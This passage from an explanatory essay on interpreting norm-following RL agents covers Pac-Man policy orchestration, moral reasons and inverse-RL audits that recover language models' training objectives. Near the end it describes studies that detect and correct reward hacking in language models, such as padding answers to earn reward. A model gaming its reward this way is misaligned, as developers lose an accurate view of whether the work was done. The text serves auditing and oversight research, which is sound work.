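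The components describe a robot that keeps its norm for the rest of the trip. Robot A's 10 is the task value of driving through this queue and then behaving as usual, including any later detours round other people. We can use it to see what would happen if the norm didn't count at this one turn. The designer has to train a policy on the task reward alone to find out how a robot without the norm would make the whole trip. Policy orchestration already trains such a policy.

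### What a switching log shows

With two policies, a log might record that the constraint policy selected the robot's action when it went round the queue. That doesn't show that the norm changed what the robot did, because the task policy might have gone round as well. To find out, an observer needs to know what each policy would have done, which is easy to add to the log because both policies are available at every step.

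Without that addition, the Pac-Man log would make the norm seem more influential than it is. At moderate trade-off weights, the constraint policy is in control whenever a ghost is scared, even on steps where both policies would eat the next dot.

The constraint policy also learned more than the constraint, since its inferred reward includes bonuses for eating dots and winning, and a penalty for losing. If it steers Pac-Man away from an ordinary ghost, the move protects his score, but the log would still label it "constraint policy", wrongly suggesting that the norm was the reason.

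To explain why the orchestrator switched, an observer can look at its estimates of the two policies' values. These depend only on a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so it is easy to see at what distance the choice changes. But the orchestrator learns from a single number that already combines task value and constraint value. If it estimates 40 for the constraint policy and 35 for the task policy, the observer can't tell how much of each estimate comes from the task and how much from the constraint, as with the Q-value of 5. To show this, the orchestrator would need to estimate the two separately.

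Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the two policies may not be directly interpretable. In the experiment, both were fairly readable because each Q-value was a weighted sum of features such as whether the next move would eat a dot and how close the nearest scared ghost was. A single policy built from the same features would have been equally readable, so this part of the agent's transparency doesn't come from having two policies.

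### A guard and a router

In December 2025, Ghasemi and Crowley proposed an agent with more than one ethical policy. They argue that a single reward compresses different moral considerations into one number and can hide the trade-offs between them. In their design, a "deontic guard" would first block any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A "context router" would then choose between a virtue policy, which aims for consistent character, and a utilitarian policy, which aims for the best outcomes. The agent would also have a safe fallback.

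The guard would be easy to inspect, since the designer could log the rule behind every blocked action. The router would be harder to inspect, because it would learn when to switch policies by interacting with other agents to achieve long-term cooperation. A log could show that the delivery robot followed its utilitarian policy at the queue, but the reason for choosing that policy would be inside the router, which is also a learned policy. Ghasemi and Crowley also allow the agent to blend its policies, and a blended action can't be traced to any one of them.

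The proposal is a conceptual framework with no experiments. It also raises the question of whether an agent can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward in the end, and suggests that this reduction may be a limit of standard reinforcement learning.

Two of their other suggestions apply to an agent with one policy. One is to test its habits by changing its partners or incentives and checking whether it still behaves well. The test with the longer queue and the roadworks is an example, and it would distinguish Robot A from Robot B without access to their Q-values.

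The other is affinity-based reinforcement learning, an existing method that penalises the agent for departing from a "virtue prior". This is a policy that the designer specifies as an example of good character. An observer can compare the trained policy with the prior in any state. If the prior gives going round the queue a probability of 0.9 and the robot goes round with probability 0.6, the task has partly overridden the norm there. The observer can't tell from this comparison which part of the task was responsible.

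### Explaining an action and justifying it

Even a complete record of how the robot chose its route doesn't establish that the choice was right. In August 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik drew on philosophy to clarify what else an observer might need. They cite a survey of explainable machine learning in which a justification "explains why a decision is a good one", whether or not it describes how the system made it. "It maximised the reward" describes how the robot chose but hardly justifies the choice. Knoks and Slavkovik add that people may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" more readily from a person than from a machine.

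They also distinguish an overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way. Saving the child is right overall, because the child will otherwise die. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though a weaker one, and it explains why you may feel you owe your friend an apology. You need an ethical theory to explain why the child's danger counts as a reason at all. A utilitarian would point to the bad consequences of a death, and a Kantian to respect for the child's dignity.

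A merged Q-value of 5 gives only an overall assessment. The components 10 and −5 are closer to reasons because they show what counted for and against driving through. But Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward allows for only one kind of moral reason. The designer could keep a separate value for each feature, such as people forced aside and promises broken.

They prefer a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values. The agent satisfies the highest-ranked value as well as it can before considering the next. This keeps moral reasons separate, but the ranking never changes from one situation to another. Saving a child matters more than keeping a promise, but in other situations the promise may matter more than another child's welfare.

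We can trace the penalty of 5 at the queue back to the couriers' behaviour, but none of these decompositions explains why it should be 5.

Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise the Pac-Man agent because its constraint reward mixes game rewards with what they call intended moral penalties, so the reward represents neither morality nor success at the game. They conclude that the system gives no principled basis for classifying Pac-Man's behaviour as moral.

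They are right about the mixture, since a bonus for winning isn't a moral consideration. In this experiment, though, someone could separate the parts by keeping the weight for ghosts and discarding the weights for dots, winning and losing. But this person would already have to know that eating ghosts was the moral issue. If a neural network had learned the features, there might be nothing labelled "ghosts" to keep.

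A better approach is to infer only the rewards needed to explain behavior that the task reward doesn't. The program that produced the demonstrations learned from the game's rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, so the correct inference is −1,000 for eating a ghost and zero for everything else.

Subtracting the game rewards from the inferred ones doesn't give this result. With the experiment's rescaled weights, the remainder is about −7 for a dot, −447 for winning, −1,130 for a ghost and +275 for losing. The positive value for losing looks like a norm in favour of it, because subtraction turns every error in the inferred proportions into part of the norm. The method has to hold the task reward fixed during the inference, as Glazier and colleagues do when they learn penalties.

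Even a correct remainder may include motives that aren't moral. For the people who keep off the garden, it would include any dislike of wet shoes as well as any respect for the owner, so someone still has to decide which parts are moral.

### Policies and rewards that people can read

An observer can read some norms without any decomposition. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm produces a list of forbidden states and actions, and a person can check whether the garden is on it. If the robot has one policy and such a list, an observer can also compare the robot's best action overall with its best permitted action, and if they differ, the list changed the robot's choice.

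In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) make inferred rewards readable by expressing them as computer code. A large language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's demonstrations. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, grid worlds with written instructions, and Android phone tasks, and they report accurate rewards that lead to strong policies.

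A programmer could find the line in such code that subtracts points for each person forced aside, and correct it if it was wrong. But the code describes the reward used in training, and the trained agent may not behave in the way that reward was meant to encourage. The observer has to examine the policy to find out whether it does.

Noothigattu and colleagues mention two ways to see inside an agent with a single policy, both from 2018. One is to write the policy as a program in a high-level language, which people can read and software can check for errors. The other is to approximate a neural network's Q-values with a decision tree that has a linear formula at the end of each branch. In tests, the tree imitated the Q-values substantially better than five alternatives.

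A tree that imitates merged Q-values will also produce merged values, so it would still give 5 for driving through the queue. It may also be least accurate in situations that were rare during training, which could include the emergencies in which a norm matters most.

### Running IRL on the agent's own behaviour

An auditor without access to the agent's code can still record its actions, run IRL on the recordings, and read the resulting weights. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with 100 recordings of their task policy, whose true reward they knew. The recovered weights below have the same total size as the true ones.

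| Event | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 |
| Winning | +500 | +122 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 |

Every weight has the correct sign, so the auditor would learn that this agent prefers to eat ghosts. The norm-abiding demonstrations produced a large negative weight for eating ghosts, so even a rough audit could distinguish an agent that follows the norm from one that doesn't.

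However, the recovered weights rank the rewards in the wrong order. They make eating a ghost worth twice as much as winning, but winning is actually worth two and a half times as much as eating a ghost. The weights may still predict ordinary play, but they could fail if Pac-Man had to choose between eating a ghost and winning.

Recordings of a merged policy yield a merged reward. If an auditor finds a weight of −50 for ghosts, the agent may have a game reward of 200 and a penalty of 250, or no game reward and a penalty of 50. To separate the game reward from the penalty, the auditor needs to know the task reward or have recordings of the agent from before it learned the norm.

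### Objectives recovered from language models

Such recordings often exist for language models. A language model is a single policy, with the prompt as its state and the text it produces as its actions. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then often adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If they keep the earlier version, an auditor can give both versions the same prompts and look for a reward that explains the difference between their responses.

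Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used IRL to find a new reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained models above toxic text from the same models before this training.

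The recovered rewards classified 84.15% and 88.52% of test sentences correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew that toxicity was the objective and built the comparisons around it. A classifier that learns from toxic and non-toxic examples should distinguish them whatever the language model's objective was. The trained models' behaviour did have some effect, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the original training had gone badly.

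The researchers also used the recovered rewards to retrain the earlier versions. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.38% before training, 6.71% after training with the original reward and 6.15% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.65%, 22.16% and 22.29%. The two rewards gave similar results for the larger model, but this is a weak test of the recovered reward because neither changed the model's behaviour much.

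Eight of the 60 versions of the reward saved during the inference performed similarly well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone designing a new reward, but an auditor wants to identify the single objective this model was trained on.

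Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They used the average reward to pick out the trained model's text from pairs written before and after training. This was correct 75.2% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion, the largest they tested, compared with 50% for guessing. For models trained to be helpful, a less clear-cut objective, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

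The audit used the data in five rounds, and the distribution over weights became much narrower with each one. This doesn't necessarily mean the audit was getting closer to the truth, because a distribution can narrow around one set of weights even if no set describes the real objective. With the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% in a version with a single round.

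The best evidence in the study comes from retraining. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The first reward had a flaw that its accuracy on pairs did not show.

They also tested whether uncertainty about the reward could warn an auditor of unusual inputs, by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts. Ranking texts by uncertainty placed one from a prompt with keywords above one from a clean prompt 86% to 88% of the time, compared with only 55% to 58% when ranking by the toxicity classifier's score. High uncertainty is therefore a useful warning that the recovered reward may be unreliable for a particular text, but it doesn't show what the model's objective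 is for that text.

Bou and colleagues also note that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that an automatic classifier replaced human judgements. The features come from the language model's internal activations, so a person can't read their weights the way one can read a penalty for eating ghosts. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report that this gives a better account of the true objective.

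Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to make the features readable too. They start from the relation

$$R(x,\tau)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\tau$ the response. $\pi_0$ is the model before the training in question, $\pi_E$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If $\beta$ is 1 and training makes one response eight times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards are 2.08 and −0.69, plus the same constant. The earlier model plays the part that the fixed task reward played for Pac-Man, since the inferred reward has to explain only what changed.

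Beigi and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this reward by picking out the newer model's response from among the earlier model's responses. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into a small number of active features. The reward becomes a sum of these features' contributions, which they call a scorecard. For example, a score of 5 might consist of 2 for accuracy and 3 for length.

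They use the scorecard to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, perhaps by writing needlessly long answers. They start with known examples and flag any feature that contributes much more to the reward in those examples than it usually does. They can then remove or penalize those features' contributions to the reward and retrain the model.

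Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between recovered and true rewards. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the recovered rewards leave at most about a fifth of the variation in the true rewards unexplained. They also report more than 90% precision in identifying the features responsible for hacking. Retraining significantly reduced hacking and kept the model's other capabilities within 3% of the original.

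Of these methods, the scorecard comes closest to splitting 5 into 10 − 5, but it splits the reward network that the auditors trained, and the language model itself may process the same text quite differently. The method also needs examples of hacking, so it is better suited to tracing a known fault than to finding an unnoticed one.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that a model trained only to imitate example texts also has an implicit reward for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. This extends IRL audits to more models. But the formula in *IR³* gives a reward for any change between two models, whatever caused it, so a recovered reward may be only a compact description of how the behaviour changed, rather than the model's real goal.

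The researchers in these experiments could compare their results with a known reward, but an auditor of a deployed model may have nothing to compare with. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that models of how people infer each other's goals could serve as another benchmark. Retraining would also remain useful, because an auditor can recognize a bad answer such as "Edit. And" without knowing the true reward.
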